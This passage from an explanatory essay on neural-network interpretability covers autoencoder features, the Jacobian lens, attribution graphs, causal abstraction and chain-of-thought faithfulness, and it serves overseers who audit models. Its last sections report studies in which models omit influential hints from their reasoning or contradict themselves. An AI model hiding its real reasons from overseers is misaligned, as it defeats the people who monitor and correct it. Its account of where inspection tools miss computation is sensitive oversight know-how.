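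Researchers find absorption by training a linear probe for the general concept and looking for inputs where the probe responds but the autoencoder's feature doesn't. Their use of the probe as the standard suggests that it is the more reliable of the two. Barez and colleagues consider methods that use labels, such as probes, more direct when the overseer knows which concept she wants to find, and they see autoencoders as a way to explore what else the network represents.

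### The same network, a different list

The features an autoencoder finds in a neural network depend partly on the random numbers its training starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only those numbers between training runs on the language model Llama 3 8B. Two runs each produced about 131,000 features, but only 30 per cent appeared in both. If the features were simply there to be found, the starting numbers shouldn't matter much.

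Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 with the same data in the same order. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature whose direction was within about 46 degrees of the original's. In hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost never that close. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. Much longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8 per cent.

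The result depends on the type of autoencoder:

| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most repeatable list also leaves out the most. Paulo and Belrose likewise found the standard type more repeatable, and their much lower overall figure comes from a larger model and a list eight times as long.

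In GPT-2, the unstable features had little effect on predictions. Removing them harmed predictions much less than removing stable features did, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to allow for their being active less often. Unstable features mostly responded to surface patterns such as punctuation and fragments of words. This is reassuring about ordinary text, but less so for an auditor looking for a rare trigger phrase.

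Together, the unstable features occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run, but each run divided that region up differently. To see how this could happen, the researchers made artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had directions of their own, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

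In the heating network, two autoencoders could find different features for the hour of the day. Hours form a circle, which takes two dimensions to represent. One autoencoder might cover it with features for six o'clock and ten o'clock, and another with features for eight o'clock and noon. Two auditors would then give the manager different lists of variables that describe the same circle.

### Reading the middle layers as words

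At the last layer, a language model multiplies its running list of numbers by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token it could produce next. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same table to earlier layers. The highest-scoring token is the one the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. This token often makes sense in late layers, but the method assumes that earlier layers store information in the same format as the last one.

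The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer. It is trained to match the model's final prediction, so it tends to skip the intermediate steps and give that prediction at early layers, which is a serious fault in a tool for tracing decisions.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which estimates what the activations tend to make the model say, now or later. They nudge the activations at a layer and calculate how the nudge changes the final layer at that token and all later ones. They average these effects over a thousand texts to get one matrix per layer, J, and then compute:

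word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the unembedding matrix, "norm" is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The averaging removes effects specific to one text. Each word also has its own direction at each layer, so the researchers can change a word as well as read it.

The researchers gave Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The answer is 8, and the word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. When they swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and changed nothing else, the model answered 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the matching answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. When Opus 4.5 worked on (4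 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 as the leading number in successively later layers.

About 25 of the lens's directions are active at a time, and they never explain more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. But they affect the model's answers far more than that share suggests. In 90 questions that involve an unstated intermediate step, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of that step into the part that the lens's directions could express and the remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in 6 per cent when the researchers held the relevant lens readings fixed.

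Other experiments found computations that do not appear in the lens. While the model read a Spanish passage, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. In a second test, the model continued a text with lines of even length. This requires some record of line length, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the model was asked how many characters the line had, and changing them changed its answer.

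A word that appears in the lens is therefore a good lead for an overseer, particularly if swapping it for another changes the decision, but she can infer little from a word's absence. The lens is also noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and its basic form covers only concepts that fit in a single token. People outside Anthropic can try it, since Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

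### Models that describe activations

An overseer would learn more from a full sentence than from a ranked list of words. A method called Patchscopes inserts an activation from one text into a second text written to make the model describe what the activation contains. If the activation represents the United Kingdom and the second text is a request for the country's largest city, the model should produce "London". But nobody trained the model to read activations placed there, so it may misreport what they contain.

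LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers instruct the target model to reply with, say, "triumphant hubris" and store its activations. They then train a second model, usually starting from a copy of the target, to use those activations to answer questions such as how the assistant is going to write. Activation oracles extend this method with more varied training questions, in the hope that the second model will also answer questions unlike those in its training.

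The answers are easy to read but hard to check, because the describing model may work out the original text from the activations and then guess how a model would respond to it, as any reader could. According to Barez and colleagues, Li and colleagues showed that systems with no access to the target's activations can pass the standard tests for such tools. Karvonen and colleagues, who developed activation oracles, found that AI agents given these or other activation-reading tools predicted a model's behavior in altered situations no better than agents that saw only the transcripts. For now, an overseer has little reason to prefer an oracle's description to a careful reading of the text.

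### Does the network use these variables?

An engineer can read the variable BH directly in Ariane 5's code, but people dispute whether a feature found in a neural network is really one of the network's variables. The feature may be a quantity that the network computes and uses, or it may be one convenient way among many of dividing up the network's activations.

The best evidence that networks have such variables comes from interventions. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the network changes its answer to the number of legs on an ant, which would be hard to explain if "spider" were only a label that the lens imposed. The direction for "ant" might already have contained some "6", so Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the answer directly. Replacing the animal took effect about 17 per cent earlier than replacing the answer, so the model was using the animal before it had computed the number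 of legs.

They also replaced "France" with "China" in the same way for every question, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. A programmer would recognise this as one variable that several routines read. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when its strength was doubled. It failed most often when the lens had shown the original concept only weakly.

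Other evidence comes from comparisons between networks. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the stable features almost entirely disappeared. The stability therefore depends on something the network learned. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models have approximately the same arrangement of concepts in the space of the Jacobian lens, except for a rotation. The method is therefore unlikely to have invented the arrangement, although both sides of the comparison use the same lens. Barez and colleagues warn that evidence of this kind of agreement between models has often proved fragile.

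One argument that features are products of the method is that autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that these features are a useful way to divide the activations, not a list of what the model "truly" uses. Leask and colleagues, cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, found that features also change with the number of features in the list, and no one knows the right number. Such differences are mathematically expected when the true directions are far from orthogonal, because different sparse combinations of them can then produce the same activations, and no amount of data will show which combination is right.

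A sensible description of a feature doesn't prove much either. On the GPT-2 with random weights, automatic descriptions could still score well at predicting when a feature would be active, even though the model had learned nothing. Even a successful intervention is not conclusive. Researchers have found a direction that makes a language model more or less likely to refuse a request, but Barez and colleagues point out that refusal may also depend on other structures that nobody has identified.

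The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The experiments with "spider" and "France" are good evidence that language models compute some intermediate quantities and use them. They don't show that any autoencoder's list of features is the right one, and the differences between runs are good evidence that none is. Where several features share a region, the region seems to belong to the network, but its division into features comes from the method. Barez and colleagues likewise advise researchers to present autoencoder features as one valid approximate description.

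Before relying on a feature, an overseer can ask for three proposed tests. Removing the feature should remove the concept from the model's behaviour, activating it alone should produce the concept, and neither should change much else. She can also ask whether the feature appeared in more than one run. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, kept those that recurred most often and used them to build new autoencoders, which explained almost as much of the variance. Even features that pass every test are only the variables in a trace, and the overseer still needs to know how they are linked into circuits.

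Some researchers change the network instead. They fix a sparse autoencoder, continue training the language model so that its activations fit the autoencoder's features, and force the feature directions to be nearly orthogonal. Each set of activations then has a single description, and the model performs its tasks almost as well as before. An overseer could be much more confident about the variables in the retrained model, but the original model, which made last month's decision, might have used different ones.

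## How far can a neural network's computation be followed from input to output?

Suppose the manager has found a reliable feature for frost in the heating network, and it was active on the night the heat pump started at four. She still doesn't know whether frost was the reason the network predicted 90 kilowatt-hours for the hour between eight and nine, or how the network got from one to the other. To find out, she needs to identify the circuit, the connected parts that carried out the computation. She can't read the circuit from the weights as she could read the fixed controller's rule, so she has to change something inside the network and see what happens to the forecast.

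### Copying a state from one night to another

In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies one internal state from the first run into the second, and measures how much the output changes. A toy version of the heating network is enough to show the arithmetic. Its only input, frost, is 1 on a frosty night and 0 on a mild one, and it has two units, a and b:

a = frost

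b = max(0, frost − a)

forecast = 50 + 40 × a + 30 × b

The manager would proceed as follows:

1. She runs the network on the frosty night and stores its states. Unit a is 1, unit b is 0 and the forecast is 90.
2. She runs it on a mild night that is otherwise the same. Both units are 0 and the forecast is 50.
3. She runs the mild night again, overwrites a with the stored 1 and lets the rest of the network recompute. Unit b stays at 0 and the forecast becomes 90.
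4. She divides this change by the difference between the two original forecasts: (90 − 50) ÷ (90 − 50) = 100 per cent.

For this pair of nights, a is sufficient, because copying it alone carries over the whole effect of the frost. To test whether a is also necessary, she puts the mild night's a into the frosty run. Now a is 0, so b becomes max(0, 1 − 0) = 1, and the forecast is 50 + 30 = 80. In the original frosty run, a produced the whole effect of 40 kilowatt-hours, but removing it lowers the forecast by only 10, which could suggest that it accounts for just a quarter. The drop is small because unit b is a backup that becomes active only when a is missing. If she also holds b at 0, its value in the original frosty run, the forecast falls to 50.

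Kevin Wang and colleagues found backups like this in GPT-2 (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2023). They studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel, each moving information between tokens in its own way. A few of these heads copied the right name to the end of the sentence. When the researchers switched those heads off, others that had contributed little took over, and the model still preferred "Mary". So an overseer who switches off a suspicious part and sees no change can't conclude that the part did nothing.

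The choice of the second input matters too. Both of the manager's nights came before working days, so her patches can't show how much the working day added to the forecast. To measure that, she would have to compare the frosty night with a frosty night before a holiday. If the network needed two states at once, copying only one of them into the mild night would do nothing, while removing either from the frosty night would undo the whole effect.

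Each patch needs another run of the network, which takes a lot of computation when there are millions of states to try. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, note that this led researchers to estimate the effects from gradients instead. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when a state changes by a tiny amount, and the gradients for all the states can be calculated together. The estimates are fast, but a tiny change may not activate a backup component that a large change would.

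### Building an attribution graph

From patching, the manager can learn that a state matters, but not what happens between that state and the output. An attribution graph is a diagram of how strongly features influenced one another and the output on one input. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic first replace part of the model with something easier to read.

The replacement is a transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it predicts the output of a feed-forward part from that part's input, using only a few active features, so it stands in for a step of the computation. In Anthropic's cross-layer version, a feature reads the running list of numbers at one layer and can write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and every later one. The largest such transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active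 per token.

To explain one output on one prompt, the researchers then do the following:

1. They run the original model and record the active features. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original's, they add an error term equal to the difference.
2. They freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each other token, at their values from this run. They also freeze the factors that the model uses for rescaling. Direct influences between features are now simple products that add up.
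3. They calculate every influence as the activation of the source times the weight of its connection to the target.
4. They prune the graph, keeping the parts with the most influence on the output.
5. They group features with similar roles into "supernodes" and name them.
6. They intervene on those features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

With invented numbers, suppose a feature for Texas has an activation of 4 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". It contributes 2.0. A feature for naming a capital contributes 1.5 and an error term 0.5, which makes 4.0 in total, so half of the input comes from Texas. If a feature for Dallas in turn supplied 60 per cent of the input to Texas, the path from Dallas through Texas carries 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 per cent. The program adds up all such paths, whatever their length:

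total influence = A + A² + A³ + ...

A is the table of direct shares, A² covers two-step paths, and so on. This calculation ignores whether an influence is positive or negative. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20 per cent. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

After the second step, the modified copy gives exactly the same output as the original because the error terms force them to match, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. Only the interventions in the last step test the graph against the model.

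### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses as its introductory example a sentence that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". It might have worked out the state first, or memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model produced words that weren't capitals.

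They then ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. Back in the Dallas sentence, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model output "Sacramento". If the model had used only the memorised route, this swap should have made no difference. Some swaps needed a much stronger intervention, mainly when the new place wasn't an American state.

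These experiments are persuasive evidence for the two steps, but weaker evidence for the details of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once and used the range of layers where the effect was largest. Lindsey and colleagues add that the intervention method guaranteed that some of the internal effects would match the graph, so they put more weight on the changed answers.

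The names of the groups are also open to criticism. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that a simplified stand-in for a model introduces outside abstractions that people can mistake for the model's own. The warning is fair, since "Texas" is a researcher's name for a handful of features in a transcoder. But Lindsey and colleagues fixed their groups and names before they intervened, and intervening on a group that only appeared to represent Texas would probably not have changed the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento.

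### How much stays out of the graph

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published come from that quarter, and they write that even in those cases their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

For one sample text, Ameisen and colleagues traced 61 per cent of the influence on the output back to the words of the prompt. The other 39 per cent began in error terms, which have no inputs and no interpretation. The same text scored 80 per cent on a more lenient measure that gives partial credit for each step. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the two figures were 37 and 78 per cent. Across its training data, the large transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of about 22 per cent.

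Without error terms, the replacement does much worse. Ameisen and colleagues tested such a replacement for an 18-layer research model on words that the model predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. The replacement's first choice matched the model's in half the cases.

Error terms can also be concentrated in the part of the computation that an overseer most needs to trace. In one test, a user asked Haiku to write a program that steals passwords, disguising the request with scrambled letters and capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal. The transcoder had learned from ordinary text, but auditors often have to explain responses to unusual inputs.

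Frozen attention causes a different kind of gap. When Haiku was asked which year the Second World War ended, with the options A (1776), B (1945) and C (1865), it answered B. According to the graph, the answer came from a feature that was active just after option B and marked it as correct. The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happened when the model selected which option to attend to. The researchers had to investigate that step by hand and understood only part of it.

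The graphs also leave out inactive features. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which other features suppress when it recognises a name. Explaining why it gave a confident wrong answer requires explaining why those features were inactive, but the graph omits them by default. Unit b in the toy network would be missing for the same reason.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions in general. For pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature on the later one. But when they made the same change in the modified copy and in the original, the results were fairly similar one layer later and diverged over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for single steps than for long chains such as a full trace from input to output.

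### Having a model read the graph

According to Neuronpedia, a website with public tools for this research, people from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have replicated and extended the work. One obstacle is that grouping and naming the features of a single graph can take a researcher one to two hours.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model, GPT-5 mini, describe each feature in a graph from texts that activated it, then sort the descriptions into groups. This cost roughly 60 cents for a graph with about 585 features. To compare the groups with human ones, the researchers gave another model a group's description and ten texts, five of which activated a feature in the group, and asked it to pick those five. It was about 82 per cent accurate with both the GPT-5 mini groups and the human ones.

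They also wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. For 97 of the questions, their program found a group of features for the intermediate state or country. In two of the other three, the features were in the graph but the program missed them. Suppressing the groups it found made the right answer less likely, and doubling their strength made it more likely.

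Researchers chose the questions because they already knew what to look for. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. Patel and colleagues also annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia and had a model pick out the most interesting. They reviewed ten and found two worth presenting. In one, the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". The graph suggests that the model was representing the river before it wrote the word, but the researchers present this as a lead and didn't test it.

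Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, build graphs from the model's own neurons, without a transcoder. They cite an earlier result that circuits made of neurons are about as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. A single neuron often responds to unrelated things, but a graph covers particular prompts, so it only has to show the neuron's role in those prompts. Unit 57 of the heating network might respond to both frost and holidays, but on a frosty working day the manager would know that frost had activated it.

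Using neurons avoids reconstruction errors because nothing replaces the model's own computation. The graph still drops neurons with little influence, and it doesn't explain why attention gives some tokens more weight than others. To name a group of neurons, the ADAG program measures which words of the prompt contributed to their activity and which possible next words they promoted. This is better than looking only at the words around where a neuron is active, because in Llama 3.1 8B the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a typical neuron only in the first three layers.

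To test the names, another model predicted those contributions from each group's description. For eight groups in the Dallas circuit, descriptions by people and by the program did about equally well on the prompt's words, with average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. On the promoted words, the program's descriptions did better, averaging 0.81 against 0.65 for people's.

### Taking the weights apart

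Features and neurons describe a network's activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead decompose the weights used to compute those activations. They split each table of weights into simple parts that add up to the original, apart from a small remainder. Each part responds to one direction in the input activations and changes the output along one direction.

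For example, one layer of the heating network might compute two numbers:

first number = 2 × frost + 1 × holiday

second number = 1 × holiday

These weights split into two parts. One adds twice the value of frost to the first number, and the other adds the value of holiday to both numbers. On a working day, holiday is 0, so the manager could delete the holiday part without changing the forecast.

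It is hard to tell which parts of a network a given input needs, because the effects of different parts can cancel out. Suppose one part adds 10 kilowatt-hours to the forecast and another subtracts 10. Deleting either one alone would change the forecast, but deleting both would not, so a test that only deletes them together would miss their effects. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that the supposedly unneeded parts can be deleted in any combination, fully or partly. They can't try every combination, so they try random ones and also search for those that change the output most.

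The decomposition was applied to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. About 10,000 parts were in use, and processing an average token required 205 of them. Unlike transcoders, the decomposition also covers attention.

In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", for example, the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6 per cent after "lost". The researchers looked for the smallest set of parts that would still predict "her" and found six, which form two short paths. One path carries information about the princess's gender to the next word, and the other responds to the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. With only these six parts, the probability of "her" rose to 89.5 per cent.

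This explanation failed the stricter test, in which the search could choose which of the other parts to delete and which to restore. The probability fell below 0.05 per cent. The six parts were enough to produce "her", but they didn't suppress the other paths that would have produced different words. An explanation that did better under the search needed 150 parts, and even then the probability fell to 44.3 per cent. Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim to understand all 150. They think much of the earlier research on circuits has the same weakness, because it tested circuits without such a search.

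The method has limits. When the researchers deleted unneeded parts at random, the model predicted text only as well as it had after about 27 per cent of its training. A 20-step search did moderate damage to the output, and a 160-step search wrecked it. The researchers also got the model to complete emoticons with the letter "o" by changing a single part by hand, but conventional training on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects.

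### Strengths of influence are not a program

Bushnaq and colleagues also draw attribution graphs between the parts they identify. A graph records how strongly one part influenced another on a given input, but they acknowledge that it doesn't contain the function that turns the earlier value into the later one, so nobody can compute the output from the graph alone.

On the frosty night, the toy network's attribution graph would show an influence of 40 from a to the forecast and none from b. A manager with only this graph would expect removing a to lower the forecast from 90 to 50. The network would instead predict 80, because b depends on a through the formula max(0, frost − a), which the graph cannot represent.

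For the office heater's PID controller, the overseer knew both the three contributions to the output and the formula behind them, so she could work out what the heater would do at any other temperature. An attribution graph shows the contributions for one input but doesn't provide a formula for calculating them for another. In Anthropic's graphs, the influences on a feature add up to its input, but only with attention patterns and error terms copied from the original model's run. To get these for a different sentence, someone would have to run the original model again.

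Overseers can still use a graph to settle some questions about a past decision, such as whether the model used Texas as an intermediate step. But to set limits in advance, they need to know what the model would do on other inputs, which requires knowing the functions. Bushnaq and colleagues have begun to study how their parts interact, but they call the results preliminary.

### When an algorithm matches a network

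Most people who ask how a network works want a short algorithm, such as "find the state, then find its capital". Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues began developing for neural networks in 2021, defines when such an answer is correct. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

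To test this, a researcher assigns each variable of the algorithm to some part of the network. She picks two inputs, runs the algorithm on one, and sets a variable to the value it would have on the other. Then she makes the matching change in the network by patching the assigned part. If the algorithm is right, its output matches the network's for every pair of inputs and every variable. In practice, researchers report the share of trials in which the outputs match.

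In the Dallas sentence, changing the state to California makes the algorithm return Sacramento. The network did the same, but that is only one successful trial. Similar swaps that Gurnee and colleagues made with the Jacobian lens worked in fewer than half of their trials at normal strength, so an algorithm like "find the country, then look up the fact" is at best a partial description of that model. The direct route from Dallas to Austin is another way a real model can depart from a simple algorithm.

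### Several explanations that pass

An algorithm can also pass every test without being the only one that does. Suppose a small network raises an alarm when exactly one of two thermometers reports a cold room, since that means one of them is probably wrong. Its middle layer has two units, which simply copy the two readings, 1 for cold and 0 for warm:

alarm = max(0, u − v) + max(0, v − u)

One engineer says that u stores the first reading and that the network compares the readings later. She tests this by copying u from one input into another. Her colleague says that the two middle units together already store whether the readings disagree, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) meaning "disagree" and (0, 0) and (1, 1) meaning "agree". He tests this by copying both units from one input into another. For all 16 combinations of inputs, the alarm does what each algorithm predicts, yet the engineers disagree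 about whether the comparison happens before or after the middle layer.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested two approaches that researchers use to explain a neural network's computation, on networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Neither approach led to a unique answer. When they looked for a circuit first and then interpreted it, they found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from an algorithm and searched for it in the network, several algorithms matched, and the same one could match different parts of the network.

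Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly general assumptions, any algorithm can match any network if the researcher may map the algorithm's variables to the network's activations in arbitrarily complicated ways. They also matched an algorithm perfectly to language models that had random weights and couldn't do the algorithm's task.

Forbidding complicated assignments rules out many spurious explanations. If a variable has to correspond to a single direction, the engineer's account of the alarm still works, but the colleague's fails because no weighted sum of u and v separates "disagree" from "agree". However, this restriction assumes that networks store their variables as directions, and some quantities, such as the hour of the day, seem to need more than one dimension.

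Stricter tests also help. The search for damaging combinations ruled out the six-part explanation of "her", which would have passed a test of sufficiency alone. But Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't know how strict such a test should be. If it is too strict, the search can exploit random noise in parts that are practically idle and reject explanations that most people would consider correct.

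Some rival explanations may also be compatible. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, its graph shows one path that uses the 6 and the 9 to find that the answer ends in 5, and another that produces an estimate of around 92. Together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, changing only the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark had instead described addition in language models in terms of positions on circles, much like the clock arithmetic of the small network in Sharkey and colleagues' example. Ameisen and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary, because theirs starts from the steps of the computation and the other from the way the model represents numbers. The accounts don't fit together completely, since some important features, such as those for sums that begin with 95, have no description in terms of circles. Ameisen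 and colleagues add that their features aren't guaranteed to be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

The networks Méloux and colleagues studied were also very small, which matters because a network with four possible inputs gives researchers few chances to catch a wrong explanation. They can test an explanation of a language model on thousands of sentences. But a language model also has far more parts from which to build an explanation, so it isn't clear that the problem shrinks as networks grow.

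Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation has to be unique, or whether it is enough that people can use it to predict and control the network. The answer depends on what an overseer wants to do. If the manager asks whether a faulty thermometer set off the alarm, both engineers will tell her to change that reading and run the network again, and they will predict the same result. But if she asks them to stop the network from comparing the two thermometers, one will work on the part after the middle layer and the other on the part before it.

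## Does a language model's own account show how it decided?

Suppose the manager puts a language-model agent in charge of the heat pump. Before starting the pump at 4 a.m., the agent writes that it expects frost and that room 12 takes five hours to warm up, so it should start the pump now. The manager can read this in ten seconds without tracing any features.

The agent's paragraph is a chain of thought, the intermediate text that a language model writes before it answers or acts. It looks like the fixed controller's log, but the network generates it one token at a time, just as it generates the answer. A programmer's code copies the controller's temperature reading into the log, and MYCIN's explanations replayed the rules it had applied. Nothing copies a language model's activations into its chain of thought, so the manager can't assume that the text is faithful.

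The agent had also read an email in which the tenant of room 12 complained about the cold. Its chain of thought doesn't mention the email, so the manager can't tell from the text whether the email made no difference or was the main reason for the early start.

### When the text carries the computation

In some tasks, a model can't reach its answer without writing out intermediate steps, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains. In a transformer, information moves from earlier layers to later ones, so a late layer's result can get back to an early layer only if the model writes a token, which then passes through all the layers. A calculation with more successive steps than the layers can hold must therefore go through the text, which serves as working memory.

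A language model can do short calculations, such as the arithmetic that the Jacobian lens revealed inside Claude Opus 4.5, without writing down intermediate results. But if the heating agent had to simulate the building hour by hour for a week, with each hour's temperatures depending on the last, it would probably have to write some of them down.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two paths for the information that determines a model's answer. It can go from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer, or directly from the prompt to the answer. If it takes the direct path, the chain of thought can be sensible and agree with the answer without having contributed to it.

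Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing that reasoning. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models, paraphrased it or added mistakes to it, then checked whether the answers changed. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a more recent finding that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. It also points out that most tests of this kind judge a whole response. An overseer may therefore learn that the reasoning mattered but not which sentence did.

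A chain of thought can be incomplete even when the model needs it. Korbak and colleagues accept that it might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning, or that a model might use words in ways people can't decode. They think current models mostly use words as people do, because the models first learned from human writing.

An explanation that the model gives after it has answered can't have been part of the computation that produced the answer. If the manager asks the agent at breakfast why it started the pump at four, the agent will read the record of the night and write a likely reason, which a different language model could also do.

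### Slipping a hint into the question

To find out whether a chain of thought omits something that mattered, researchers add a known influence and look for it in the text:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for instance that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, they count the hint as having influenced it.
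4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The result is a rate:

acknowledgement rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of this test in 2025, on two models that are now old. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of the answers that the hint had influenced, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Chains of thought that did not mention the hint tended to be longer than those that did, so the length of an explanation did not indicate that it was complete.

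Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. He used 498 questions and obtained 10,276 influenced answers, with an overall acknowledgement rate of 69.7 per cent. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the size of the model did little to explain them. The type of hint mattered more:

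| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's experiment and 39 per cent in the earlier one, so the difference between the two experiments doesn't show that models became twice as faithful in a year. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that the judges used different criteria. The scores depend heavily on the choice of judge. Young's main judge was a language model, and when he instead used a combination of keyword rules and three other models, the overall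 rate rose to 82.6 per cent and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3 to 98.9 per cent. Small changes in a prompt can also alter an answer for no obvious reason, so a switch to the hinted answer doesn't prove for certain that the hint influenced the model.

Young also searched for words connected with the hint. They appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. A customer who sees only the answer would usually not find out about the hint, even when a developer could by reading the chain of thought.

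Models can also give unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions instead. A model might answer "yes" both when asked whether X is larger than Y and when asked whether Y is larger than X, and give an argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real reason for its answer. Models trained to reason at length contradicted themselves in this way less often, but still did so.

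### Influences that arrive through a tool

The heating agent read the tenant's complaint by opening a mailbox, whereas Young's hints were part of the question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters. In one of their scenarios, a county board votes on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model has information suggesting that the user is liberal or conservative. The information is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer them. It arrives either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call.

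Gema and colleagues asked for more than a mention of the user's views. They counted a decision as recorded only if the chain of thought stated an intention to fit the answer to those views. They then calculated how often the influence would escape a reader:

unrecorded adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

If half the answers follow the user's preference and the reasoning records the decision to do so in 60 per cent of those, then 20 per cent of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the preference with no record of that decision in the reasoning.

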